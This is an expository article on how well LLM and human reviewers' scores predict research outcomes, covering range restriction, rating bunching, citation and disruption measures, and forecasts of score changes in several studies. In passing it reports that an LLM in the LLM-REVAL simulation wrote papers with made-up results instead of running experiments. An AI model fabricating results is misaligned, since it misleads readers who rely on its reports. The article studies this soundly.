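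Fifty of the papers were rejections with human scores from 1 to 4, and the other fifty were acceptances with scores from 6 to 9. Leaving out the middle makes the papers differ more than a normal batch of submissions would, which raises the correlation. The range-restriction formula still works, but $u$ is now greater than 1 and describes the human scores instead of the judge's. According to Carretta and Ree, earlier work showed that the formulas can correct this kind of inflation but found no example of anyone using them to do so.

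The size of the correction depends on how extreme the chosen papers were. If they resembled the top and bottom quarters of a bell-shaped distribution of scores, a correlation of 0.50 would correspond to about 0.39 among all submissions, or about 0.31 if they resembled the top and bottom tenths. The accuracy figure is also inflated, because Li and colleagues left out the papers whose decisions any reviewer would find hardest to predict.

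Li and colleagues wanted to check that the reviewer behaved enough like people for a simulation, and clear cases are reasonable for that. But the result doesn't show that LLM reviewers succeed where the Genesys reviewers failed. Li and colleagues left out the close calls and compared the reviewer's judgments with human opinions of finished papers. Cheng and colleagues compared the Genesys reviewers' ratings of unbuilt designs, nearly all between 4 and 5, with the designs' later benchmark results.

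### Bunched ratings

Ratings that lie close together don't in themselves weaken a correlation, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the ratings. A judge that used only the range from 4.1 to 4.3 could still rank designs perfectly. However, bunching can lower the correlation in two ways.

The same amount of noise matters more when scores vary less overall. Suppose that repeated ratings of one proposal have a standard deviation of 0.08. Reliability would then be 0.47 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose scores have an overall standard deviation of 0.11, and 0.99 for o1-preview, whose scores have an overall standard deviation of 0.72.

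The other is rounding. Imagine a judge with a finely graded opinion that reports only two ratings, giving the higher one to a share $p$ of proposals. If the underlying opinion is bell-shaped, the correlation becomes

$$r \times \frac{h}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $h$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. An even split keeps 80% of the correlation. If the higher rating goes to only 10% of proposals, 58% remains, and if it goes to 2%, only 35%. Five evenly used ratings would lose very little. GPT-4o did use five, but with a standard deviation of 0.13 most of its proposals must have had one of a few neighbouring values.

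Neither noise nor rounding can turn a positive correlation negative. When a gate removes low-rated proposals, the judge's scores may be more predictive than the remaining data show. Unlike this range restriction, noise and rounding reduce the information in the scores themselves. If a judge gives almost every proposal a 4.2, a system that selects by score can't use any other differences the judge could have detected.

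### Pooling judges with different scales

The single correlation for Genesys mixes generous reviewers with strict ones. Suppose that each judge has the same correlation $r$ with the outcome and reviews equally good designs. If judge $j$ gives a share $w_j$ of the ratings, with mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, the pooled correlation is

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = r \times \frac{\sum w_j s_j}{\sqrt{\sum w_j s_j^2 + \sum w_j (m_j - \bar{m})^2}}$$

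where $\bar{m}$ is the overall mean. The last term in the denominator is the spread that comes purely from some judges being more generous than others. With the means, standard deviations and selection probabilities of the four Genesys reviewers, the fraction is 0.72, and a true 0.30 would come out as 0.22. The loss is probably smaller among approved designs, because every reviewer's passing ratings fall between 4.0 and 5.0.

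Pooling scores from strict and generous judges can weaken a correlation, or reverse it if the generous judges end up with the weaker designs. Genesys chose reviewers at random, so strict reviewers didn't start with better proposals. But they may reject more of the bad ones or get better revisions, so the designs they accept may be better despite lower scores.

Suppose two judges each approved half the designs in a dataset. Within each judge's designs, ratings correlate with fitness at 0.05, with standard deviations of 0.12 for ratings and 0.04 for fitness. The strict judge's ratings of approved designs average 0.15 lower than the lenient judge's, but those designs average 0.01 higher in fitness. When the two sets are pooled, the correlation is about −0.02. Higher ratings then go with slightly worse designs overall, even though each judge's own ratings weakly predict fitness and the strict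 judge selects better designs on average.

### Third variables

The strict and lenient judges are one case of a general problem, in which something else affects both the rating and the outcome. If a third variable $z$ is the only connection between them, their correlation is the product $r_{xz}r_{yz}$, which is negative when $z$ raises one and lowers the other. The partial correlation shows what remains after allowing for $z$:

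$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In Genesys, a design's date is unlikely to explain a weak or negative correlation between rating and fitness, and may even have made the correlation look higher. Date could matter in an evolutionary search because later designs build on earlier successes. The reported correlation of 0.14 with a design's place in the sequence may describe either ratings or fitness. If it describes ratings, and fitness rose as steadily as the population averages suggest (a correlation of around 0.5), date would have added about 0.07 to the correlation between rating and fitness. Removing that effect would turn an observed 0.04 into roughly −0.03. If the 0.14 describes fitness, date matters less. It could produce a correlation of −0.04 by itself only if ratings had fallen over time, with a correlation of about −0.29.

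A design's fitness also depends on the model sizes at which Genesys tested it, but Genesys did not use the reviewer's rating to choose those sizes. Size therefore adds variation in fitness that is unrelated to the rating. If size had a correlation of 0.5 with fitness, this extra noise would weaken the correlation between rating and fitness by 13% without changing its sign.

Originality is a better candidate for explaining a negative correlation. Cheng and colleagues found that proposals written by GPT-4o led to slightly fitter designs than most, and that the model sometimes proposed safe, simple variants of the transformer. They suspected that such designs gained fitness at the expense of novelty. The reviewers' instructions were to reward innovation. If originality had a correlation of 0.3 with the rating and −0.3 with fitness, it would contribute −0.09 to the correlation between the two,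 lowering the invented judge's 0.054 to about −0.04.

If a judge's rating rewards originality at the expense of benchmark scores, the weak or negative correlation would be a real failure to predict fitness, not a statistical artefact. A system meant to achieve high benchmark scores should not use such a rating to choose designs, even if the judge correctly identifies which ones are original. Holding originality constant would show whether the judge can also recognise performance, but not whether its rating helps to choose designs.

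Writing style may also weaken the correlation or make it negative. In the LLM-REVAL simulation, an LLM wrote papers on the same topics as real conference submissions, and to save time it made up plausible results instead of running experiments. The LLM reviewer preferred the LLM-written paper in 66% of comparisons and the human-written one in 26%. Human annotators did not share this preference. Li and colleagues attribute it partly to a bias toward the vocabulary and sentence structure of LLM-written text. In a collection that mixed both kinds of paper, the reviewer's scores could easily correlate negatively with whether the findings held up, even if it judged well among the LLM-written papers and among the human-written ones.

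### The same dispute about human reviewers

Researchers have argued over similar results for human experts' scores. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score grant applications and converts the scores to percentiles, where 0 is best. In 2015, two economists compared the scores of 137,215 grants funded from 1980 to 2008 with the grants' later publications and citations. They concluded that the panels had real insight. After adjusting for field, year and the applicant's record, they found that a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

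In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) re-analysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. They argued that this was the range that mattered, because applications with worse scores were seldom funded any more. Scores accounted for only 0.78% of the variation in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. If one grant were picked from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and leave the choice among them to a lottery.

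This looks like a textbook case of range restriction, but the narrower range made surprisingly little difference. In the economists' simplest straight-line estimate, each extra point went with 5.3 fewer citations. The standard deviations were 10.2 points for scores and 574 for citations, so the correlation in the full set was

$$\frac{5.3 \times 10.2}{574} \approx 0.09$$

in the direction of better scores and more citations. Keeping only scores up to 20 cut their standard deviation to about 5.6 and should have reduced the correlation to about 0.05. It stayed near 0.09 because the line was steeper among the best applications, where each point went with 9.6 fewer citations.

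The two teams disagree mostly about how to describe the same weak relationship. A 15% difference in average citations is useful to an agency that funds thousands of grants, but it barely helps predict how one grant will do, because citations vary so much from grant to grant. The median grant in the full set had 116 citations and the mean was 291. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% had no citations.

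Neither analysis can show whether the panels rejected the right applications, since both include only funded grants. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH, examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded applications had scores of 30 or better. About 15% of the funded applications were funded ahead of others with better scores. Staff had chosen these as promising and often negotiated changes, in which case the score described an earlier version of the project. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that correlations among funded grants are not a valid test of peer review.

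Hand-picking of this kind can reverse a correlation, and a slight sign of this appears in the economists' data. Among the 1% or so of grants that won funding with scores worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations. Overall, though, better scores went with more citations despite the hand-picking. The link became stronger when the economists kept only scores of 15 or better, a range in which the NIH funded almost 93% of applications.

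Fang and colleagues also suggest that some of the correlation could come from when the grants were awarded. Funding became more competitive over the years, so recent grants tend to have better scores, and papers in general now collect more citations. The economists had tested for this by comparing only grants that the same panel had scored in the same year. In that comparison, a 10-point worse score went with 19.6% fewer citations, up slightly from 18.6% without the restriction. For publications, the drop shrank from 14.6% to 8.8%, so about 40% of that link came from differences between fields and years.

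## Which outcome to compare with: execution, publication and citations

The same scores can predict one outcome better than another, as the NIH panels' scores did with citations and publications. The choice of outcome matters more for LLM judges, and in one case it changes the sign of the correlation. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system for generating research ideas, similarly distinguishes rubric grades, which measure whether an idea looks good, from the predictions of a model trained on past reviews, which estimate the idea's chances of acceptance.

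### Papers that appeared later

Many research ideas have no benchmark that could measure their quality, so *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used later publications instead. Jiang had a language model propose ideas based on literature published before June 2023, then checked whether other researchers published something similar over the next 30 months.

The 200 ideas covered ten AI topics, such as diffusion models and hallucination. Half came from a retrieval system that started from an existing paper and looked up related ones. The other half came from a baseline in which the same model received only the topic's name and a general request for an idea.

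Jiang compared each idea with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. A program called SPECTER2 turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A paper counted as a match if it was among the 20 most similar to the idea and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Each matching paper $p$ then got an impact score:

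$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

Here $\hat{c}(p)$ is the paper's citation count, rescaled to run from 0 for the least-cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most cited. The term $v(p)$ is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. With $\mathcal{M}(i)$ for the set of papers that match idea $i$, the idea's score is the highest impact among them, or 0 if there are none:

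$$\text{HindSight}(i) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{M}(i)} h(p)$$

The LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, rated every idea three times from 1 to 10 on four qualities, and Jiang averaged the ratings. Their rank correlations with the HindSight score were:

| Judge's rating | Retrieval system | p-value | Baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.29 | 0.003 | −0.14 | 0.164 |
| Expected impact | −0.22 | 0.025 | −0.15 | 0.135 |
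| Feasibility | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.951 |
| Overall quality | −0.08 | 0.457 | −0.12 | 0.219 |

The judge also gave the two systems almost the same overall ratings, 7.44 and 7.40, although the retrieval system's average HindSight score was 0.297 and the baseline's was 0.119. Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research.

The row for overall quality matters most to someone choosing which ideas to pursue, and it shows no sign that the ratings usefully predict HindSight scores. Of the 43 retrieval ideas with above-median overall ratings, 17 (40%) had an above-median HindSight score, compared with 23 of the other 57 (also 40%). With 100 ideas, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.2, so a weak positive link remains possible.

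The negative correlation with novelty is harder to interpret, because it partly results from how the outcome is measured. An idea scores well on this outcome only if it closely resembles a published paper, and an idea that resembles papers from 2024 probably also resembles papers from 2022 on the same subject. A judge that correctly recognised unusual ideas would therefore tend to get a negative correlation. Jiang accepts that the method may undervalue revolutionary ideas. The correlation may also be more negative because the judge, Qwen3-32B, came out in 2025 and its training data probably included many of the later papers, so it could rate an idea that anticipated one of them as unoriginal.

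The results for impact and feasibility may be due to chance. With eight tests, there is a fair chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Only the retrieval system's novelty result meets the resulting threshold of 0.006. The table also doesn't show that the judge did differently on the two sets of ideas. The baseline's −0.14 for novelty is not significantly different from zero, but it is also not significantly different from the retrieval system's −0.29.

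Citations also affect the HindSight score less than their weight of 0.6 suggests, because a few papers collect most of the citations and $\hat{c}$ is close to 0 for nearly all the others. The retrieval system's median score was 0.403, and 0.4 of that almost certainly came from the conference term. For a typical idea, then, the score depends mostly on whether a similar paper got into a leading conference. An idea in a crowded field has up to 20 chances of such a match.

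The dates are also a problem. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the ideas, and its training data runs to December 2023. Jiang treats the six months after June 2023 as a safety margin, but the model could have learned from papers published in those months, which it was supposed to anticipate. One of Jiang's examples of success is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, an August 2023 paper with 1,397 citations. Both systems used the same model, so this doesn't by itself explain the gap between them, but it could have affected which ideas scored well.

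HindSight is therefore decent evidence that one judge's overall ratings didn't predict which ideas would resemble conference papers, but much weaker evidence that LLM judges in general are wrong about novelty.

### Ideas that researchers carried out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took the more expensive approach of having people carry out the ideas. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. Experts had written some, and an LLM system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. Expert reviewers had rated them all in an earlier study.

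Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Forty-three researchers finished their projects, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. They spent 103 hours each on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers rated the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

This study shows how hard it is to tell from a proposal how a project will turn out. It doesn't test LLM judges, since people did all the judging, both before and after the projects.

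| Rating (1 to 10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four ratings. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random instead of choosing the best-rated ones, so the difference can't be explained by selecting ideas whose high ratings were partly luck.

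A fall in the average doesn't show whether the reviewers had put individual ideas in the right order. An appendix gives the correlations between the ratings before and after:

| Rating | AI ideas, Pearson | AI ideas, Spearman | Human ideas, Pearson | Human ideas, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | −0.39 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
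| Overall | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The effectiveness scores come closest to comparing a forecast with its result, because the first reviewers rated how well they expected a method to work and the later reviewers rated how well it had worked. The correlations between these scores are close to zero. The negative correlations for excitement look worse, but none of the sixteen correlations is statistically significant, which would require a value beyond about ±0.40 with 24 ideas or about ±0.46 with 19. The study is too small to distinguish reviewers with no foresight from reviewers with a modest amount.

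Separate correlations for AI and human ideas also leave out the reviewers' clearest mistake, which was in how they compared the two groups. Before the projects began, they expected the AI ideas to be 1.2 points more effective than the human ones. Afterwards, the AI ideas were rated 0.7 points lower, although with 43 projects a difference of that size could be chance. Anyone who had chosen ideas by expected effectiveness would have spent most of the budget on AI ideas and probably gained nothing.

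Changes to the ideas explain little of the fall. The researchers made about three changes per project, all to experimental details such as the datasets. In six AI projects, they used automatic evaluation instead of the planned human evaluation, but leaving those six out doesn't change the conclusions.

A better explanation is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would deserve a place at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they failed. Once there were results, almost all the reviewers took them into account. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned before.

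The early ratings were closer to judgments of how good an idea would be if it worked than to predictions of whether it would work. The Genesys reviewers, who also had no results to go on, had a similar task.

Automated experiments can replace the second set of reviewers with measurements. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas and wrote the code to test them. The outcome was the accuracy or error of the resulting model on held-out data. This measure doesn't depend on reviewers' taste, but it still depends on how well each idea is coded. The two Claude models got far more of their ideas to run than GPT-5 did, and an idea that never runs may still be good if the code was the problem.

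Si and colleagues had their reviewers check for this kind of difference. Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both groups, and both groups' projects stayed about equally close to the original ideas.

### Citations and disruption

Published papers come with citation counts, so a researcher can check a judge on thousands of them without running an experiment. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) review papers from a collection of 28,033, mostly submissions to machine-learning conferences. The models agreed poorly with the human reviewers. Among the five that rated papers from the title, abstract and keywords, the highest correlation with human scores was 0.15. The models' scores were also typically three to five points higher on a 10-point scale.

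As stand-ins for human reviewers, these are poor judges. But one of them, gpt-oss-120b, did at least as well as the humans at predicting citations:

| Outcome | Measure | gpt-oss-120b | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations after five years | Correlation | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Hit paper (top 1% by citations in its field) | AUC | 0.600 | 0.573 |
| Disruption | Correlation | −0.21 | −0.09 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hit has a higher score than a randomly chosen paper that isn't one, so 0.5 is guessing. Disruption is about whether later researchers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. The usual index is

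$$D = \frac{n_f - n_b}{n_f + n_b + n_k}$$

where $n_f$ is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, $n_b$ the number that cite both, and $n_k$ the number that cite only the references. With 10, 30 and 60 such papers, $D$ is −0.2, which marks the work as mildly consolidating.

The same scores thus correlate at 0.21 with one outcome and −0.21 with another. Ratings from gpt-oss-120b could help somewhat in a system for finding solid additions to an active field, but a system for finding work that changes a field's direction would do slightly better by favoring the low-rated papers.

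The model's lead over the human reviewers is doubtful. Akella and colleagues tried nine models, and the best result of nine is probably partly luck. The dataset also leaves out ordinary papers that the human reviewers correctly rated low, which makes their scores look less predictive than they were. It contains only hits that they recognised, hits that they missed, and other papers that they rated too highly.

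gpt-oss-120b may also have recognised some of the papers, since they date from 2017 to 2023 and it came out in 2025. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen and Zhao, 2026) tested 17 models with multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer-science papers. For papers from 2024, the models' recognition of a paper correlated at 0.19 with its citations. Those papers had almost no citations when the models were trained, so recognition presumably reflected the early attention they received. Recognition alone can therefore produce a correlation nearly as large as 0.21, without any judgement of quality. Recognition would not help a model judge a new proposal that nobody has discussed.

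Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, largely avoid this problem. They used GPT-4o-mini, which came out before the submission deadline for the papers they studied, from the 2025 ICLR conference. They compared several ways of getting a score from the model. In direct rating, it grades one paper at a time. In group rating, it grades five together. In Elo rating, it picks the better of two papers, and a formula from chess turns the wins and losses into scores. For 126 papers with citation counts, the rank correlations were:

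| Source of the score | Correlation with reviewers' scores | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| Direct rating | 0.293 | 0.238 |
| Group rating | 0.242 | 0.380 |
| Human reviewers | n/a | 0.568 |

Group rating agreed least with the human reviewers, so a researcher choosing a method by that agreement would have discarded it, but it predicted citations best of the three. With only 126 papers, the order could easily change. However, when the human score was held constant, group rating's correlation with citations was still 0.304, while those of the other two methods fell to 0.14 or less and were no longer significant. Its ratings seem to contain information about future citations that the reviewers' scores didn't.

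Human reviewers' scores correlated with citations at 0.568 in Huang and Zhou's study, compared with 0.14 in the study by Akella and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team chose its papers. Huang and Zhou started from a sample with equal numbers of papers at most score levels. Such a sample has more very good and very bad papers than a normal batch, which raises correlations. Publicity from acceptance can't fully explain the higher correlation, because human scores still correlated with citations at 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones.

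LLMs do better when the question is about citations and the answer is fairly clear. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models two papers from the same field and period and asked which had more citations. GPT-5.4 was right on 81.6% of pairs, and a smaller model the team trained on citation data was right on 82.7%. An answer counted only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The papers in each pair differed clearly in citations, and closer pairs would be harder. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training period, so it hadn't just memorised which papers were popular.

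Patent citations are another outcome, closer to practical use. In *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the likely patent citations of 107,615 biotechnology papers ten years after publication. Within fields, the rank correlation between ratings and actual patent citations ranged from 0.06 in business and management to 0.49 in pharmacology. Across fields, the correlation between average ratings and average patent citations was 0.90.

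Averaging cancels out much of the luck of individual papers and leaves the differences between fields. A funder deciding which fields to watch could use the 0.90 figure. For choosing among ideas in the same field, as most research systems do, the lower figures apply instead.

Disruption is the least settled of these outcomes. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) tried several measures of it on 36,113 ICLR papers. The index $D$ was available for only 35% of them, and its values bunched near 0 and 1 because the papers seldom cited one another. Human review scores had no relation to disruption when it was measured by following longer chains of citations.

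Huang also had GPT-4o-mini rate each paper's potential for disruption. The ratings had an AUC of 0.75 against labels from another LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, although only nine of the 50 labelled papers were positive. Their AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing, against the list of the 2% most-cited papers. Huang had told the model not to confuse disruption with citations, so the low AUC isn't exactly a failure at the task. But anyone who checked the ratings only against the other LLM's labels would have thought them fairly good.

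### What each outcome misses

Benchmark scores don't measure novelty. A copy of the standard transformer would get the transformer's fitness score, and an original design might score lower until someone tuned it. The near-zero correlation in Genesys counts against using the reviewer to find high-performing designs, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer could recognise original ones.

Citation counts depend partly on a topic's popularity, because a paper on a popular topic has more potential readers who might cite it. An important paper on an unpopular topic may wait years for citations. The HindSight score has the same weakness, since an idea scores zero unless other people chose to work on something similar within 30 months. According to Lindner and Nakamura, scientists choose what to cite largely for how well it will persuade readers, which favors studies with striking, statistically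 significant results.

*Pandora's Box*, a commentary on attempts to repeat published experiments in psychology, economics and general science, describes a study in which findings that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded. The scores of a judge that was good at spotting unreliable work could therefore correlate negatively with citations. Experts in those fields had predicted fairly well which findings would replicate, so people can sometimes predict replication even when the findings that fail are cited more.

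The pattern isn't universal. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* compares models that other researchers could and couldn't reproduce. For 2013 to 2020, the reproducible ones had 3.4 more citations on average, or about 30% more. How closely citations track sound work seems to depend on the field, so results from checking an LLM judge against citations in one field may not apply to another.

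Reviewers who score projects after execution base their scores on real results, but the scores are still opinions, and reviewers disagree. Huang and Zhou estimate that a single ICLR reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.33, and the average of about four reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.66. Si and colleagues had four or five reviewers for each finished project. If those reviewers were about as consistent as ICLR's, even the scores of a judge who knew every project's true quality would have correlated at only about 0.81 with the reviewers' average.

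## Asking the judge for a forecast instead of a grade

When asked for a forecast, the judge predicts the measured outcome itself, such as the accuracy a program will reach after a change. Unlike a grade of 4 out of 5, which doesn't predict any particular result, a forecast can turn out to be wrong. Some researchers ask the judge an easier version of the question by having it predict which of two ideas will score higher.

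Bansal and colleagues asked the judge to predict the score a solution would get after a proposed change. They gave it a description of the task, the current solution's complete code and score, the name of the metric, the proposed change and the lines of code that implemented it. They also warned the judge that changes sometimes help, sometimes hurt and sometimes do nothing.

In one case, the current solution had a log loss (a measure of error, so lower is better) of 0.432. The proposal was to train a second model and average the two models' predictions, which lowered the log loss to 0.361. A judge that forecast 0.40 would have been right about the direction but missed more than half of the improvement. The Genesys reviewers graded proposals without having to predict a score.

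### Forecasts for 269 changes

Bansal and colleagues used eight old competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The tasks included identifying dog breeds, predicting taxi fares and detecting toxic comments. Each task began with a solution that would have placed near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. An LLM proposed four changes to it, wrote the code and trained the resulting models, then proposed two further changes to each of the four new solutions. Three LLMs each did this for every task, producing 288 ideas in total. The researchers left out 19 because a run failed or a judge returned no usable forecast.

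To compare tasks with different metrics, they divided each change in score by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of changes on the same task, and set the sign so that a positive change was an improvement. Five models then forecast all 269 changes.

| Judge | $R^2$ | Slope of forecast on actual change | Average actual change per 1σ forecast | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80σ | 82% |
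| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72σ | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68σ | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72σ | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62σ | 69% |

An $R^2$ of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.70, far above any in the Genesys experiment. With 269 ideas, the 95% interval for that $R^2$ is about 0.40 to 0.57, or slightly wider because many of the ideas build on one another. The order of the top three models is therefore uncertain, but all three are clearly ahead of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

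Every slope is below 1. When a change really improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had forecast about 1.2σ on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate the size of changes. That is true of the large changes, looking back, but it would also be true of a judge whose forecasts were as good as its information allowed. Suppose that the actual change $y$ is the forecast $\hat{y}$ plus an unforeseeable part that is unrelated to it. Then the slope of forecast on actual change is

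$$\frac{\text{cov}(\hat{y}, y)}{\text{var}(y)} = \frac{\text{var}(\hat{y})}{\text{var}(y)} = R^2$$

so a well-calibrated judge with an $R^2$ of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61. Someone using the forecasts needs the opposite line, which starts from the forecast and gives the average result. Its slope is $R^2$ divided by the published slope, shown in the table's fourth column. When Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of 1σ, the average improvement was about 0.8σ. By this measure, all five models overstated the changes.

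The forecasts were much better on some tasks than on others. For Opus 5.5, $R^2$ was 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. For GPT-6 Astra, it ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Part of this variation is probably chance, since each task had only about 34 ideas and a few large score changes can strongly affect $R^2$. In a task about requests for free pizza, for example, one idea improved the score by 2.75σ. With 34 ideas, that change alone makes up about a fifth of the task's total squared variation. The idea was to add a column showing whether the pizza giver's name was known, which presumably reveals much about whether the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 forecast a drop of 0.54σ.

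More reasoning helped the three stronger models. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, $R^2$ rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for the other two models. Giving the three stronger models only the description of the idea, without the code changes, made their forecasts worse. Adding a summary of the data with 20 sample rows helped only Opus 5.5. Of these effects of context, only the total gain for Opus 5.5 from the bare idea to the full prompt exceeded the margin of error.

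A judge can forecast a result from a description only if the result doesn't depend mostly on who writes the code. To test whether it does, Bansal and colleagues had Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each carry out the same 66 ideas. The two results were within 0.25σ of each other in 58 cases, and identical in 25 of those. The other eight were mostly open-ended ideas, such as adding unspecified extra data, and runs that one model had cut short.

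They also looked for self-preference, the known tendency of LLM judges to favour their own work. Three of the five judges had written ideas for the study. After adjusting for each judge's general optimism and for how the other judges rated the same idea, a model's forecasts for its own ideas were 0.01σ higher, with an interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ. The forecasts therefore show no meaningful self-preference. Grades might still show some, because taste can influence a grade more than a forecast.

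Each idea ran only once, so some of the variation that the judges failed to predict was training noise, and even a perfect judge would have had an $R^2$ below 1. On the other hand, participants in these famous competitions have discussed their methods online for years. The judges' training data may have included many of these methods, and that knowledge would help less with a new problem.

### Picking the better of two ideas

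More than a year earlier, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had tried the easier question in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of methods that a conference paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The judge read a summary of both methods, without the results, and picked the one it predicted had won on more benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included a method published after the judge's training data ended, and paid annotators had checked the pairs against the original papers.

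Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of the pairs, and reasoning models such as o1 and o3 did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and their outcomes and gave it a search tool that summarised related papers, which raised its accuracy to 77%. When they trained it on its own written reasoning instead, its accuracy was only 48%, probably because a model that could barely do the task produced poor reasoning to learn from. The older GPT-3.5-turbo improved only from 45% to 54% when trained on the same 6,000 pairs.

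Wen and colleagues counted a model as correct only if it picked the right answer in both orders, as in Tong and colleagues' citation test, so random guessing would score only about 25%. They describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but a model that was consistent on three-quarters of the pairs, and right on 70% of those, would score about 52%. The untrained models may therefore have had some ability to predict outcomes that was hidden by their sensitivity to order.

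Picking the newer method is also an obvious shortcut in published comparisons, since researchers seldom publish a method that loses to older ones. Wen and colleagues found that the trained system was about as accurate when the older method won as when the newer one did. They also had an LLM suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised method, and tested 289 of them. The system averaged 81% accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% on pairs where it gave the wrong one. Superficial features seem to have helped a little, but they can't account for most of the result.

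The comparison with human experts is less certain. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs. Five people judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). A difference of seven pairs could be partly luck. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the human figure to 60%.

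The test most relevant to a research system used unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues' study. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to beat, and their system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. Still, the human reviewers' expectations of effectiveness in Si and colleagues' study had almost no correlation with the later ratings.

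Some models may do better when asked for a choice than for a number. In early trials for *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) found that language models were unreliable at forecasting scores. The researchers instead had the model compare candidate programs in pairs, in a knockout tournament, and showed it the scores of programs the system had already run. The system's results improved. However, a choice doesn't show whether the winner is expected to be slightly or much better.

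### Beating a naive forecast

Scores often change little from one version of a program to the next, so a forecast of "the same as last time" can look accurate. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating forecasts of the change in score, where a judge that always predicted no change would have had no correlation with the results. Researchers who measure errors in forecasts of the score itself need to compare the judge with simple rules, such as repeating the last score.

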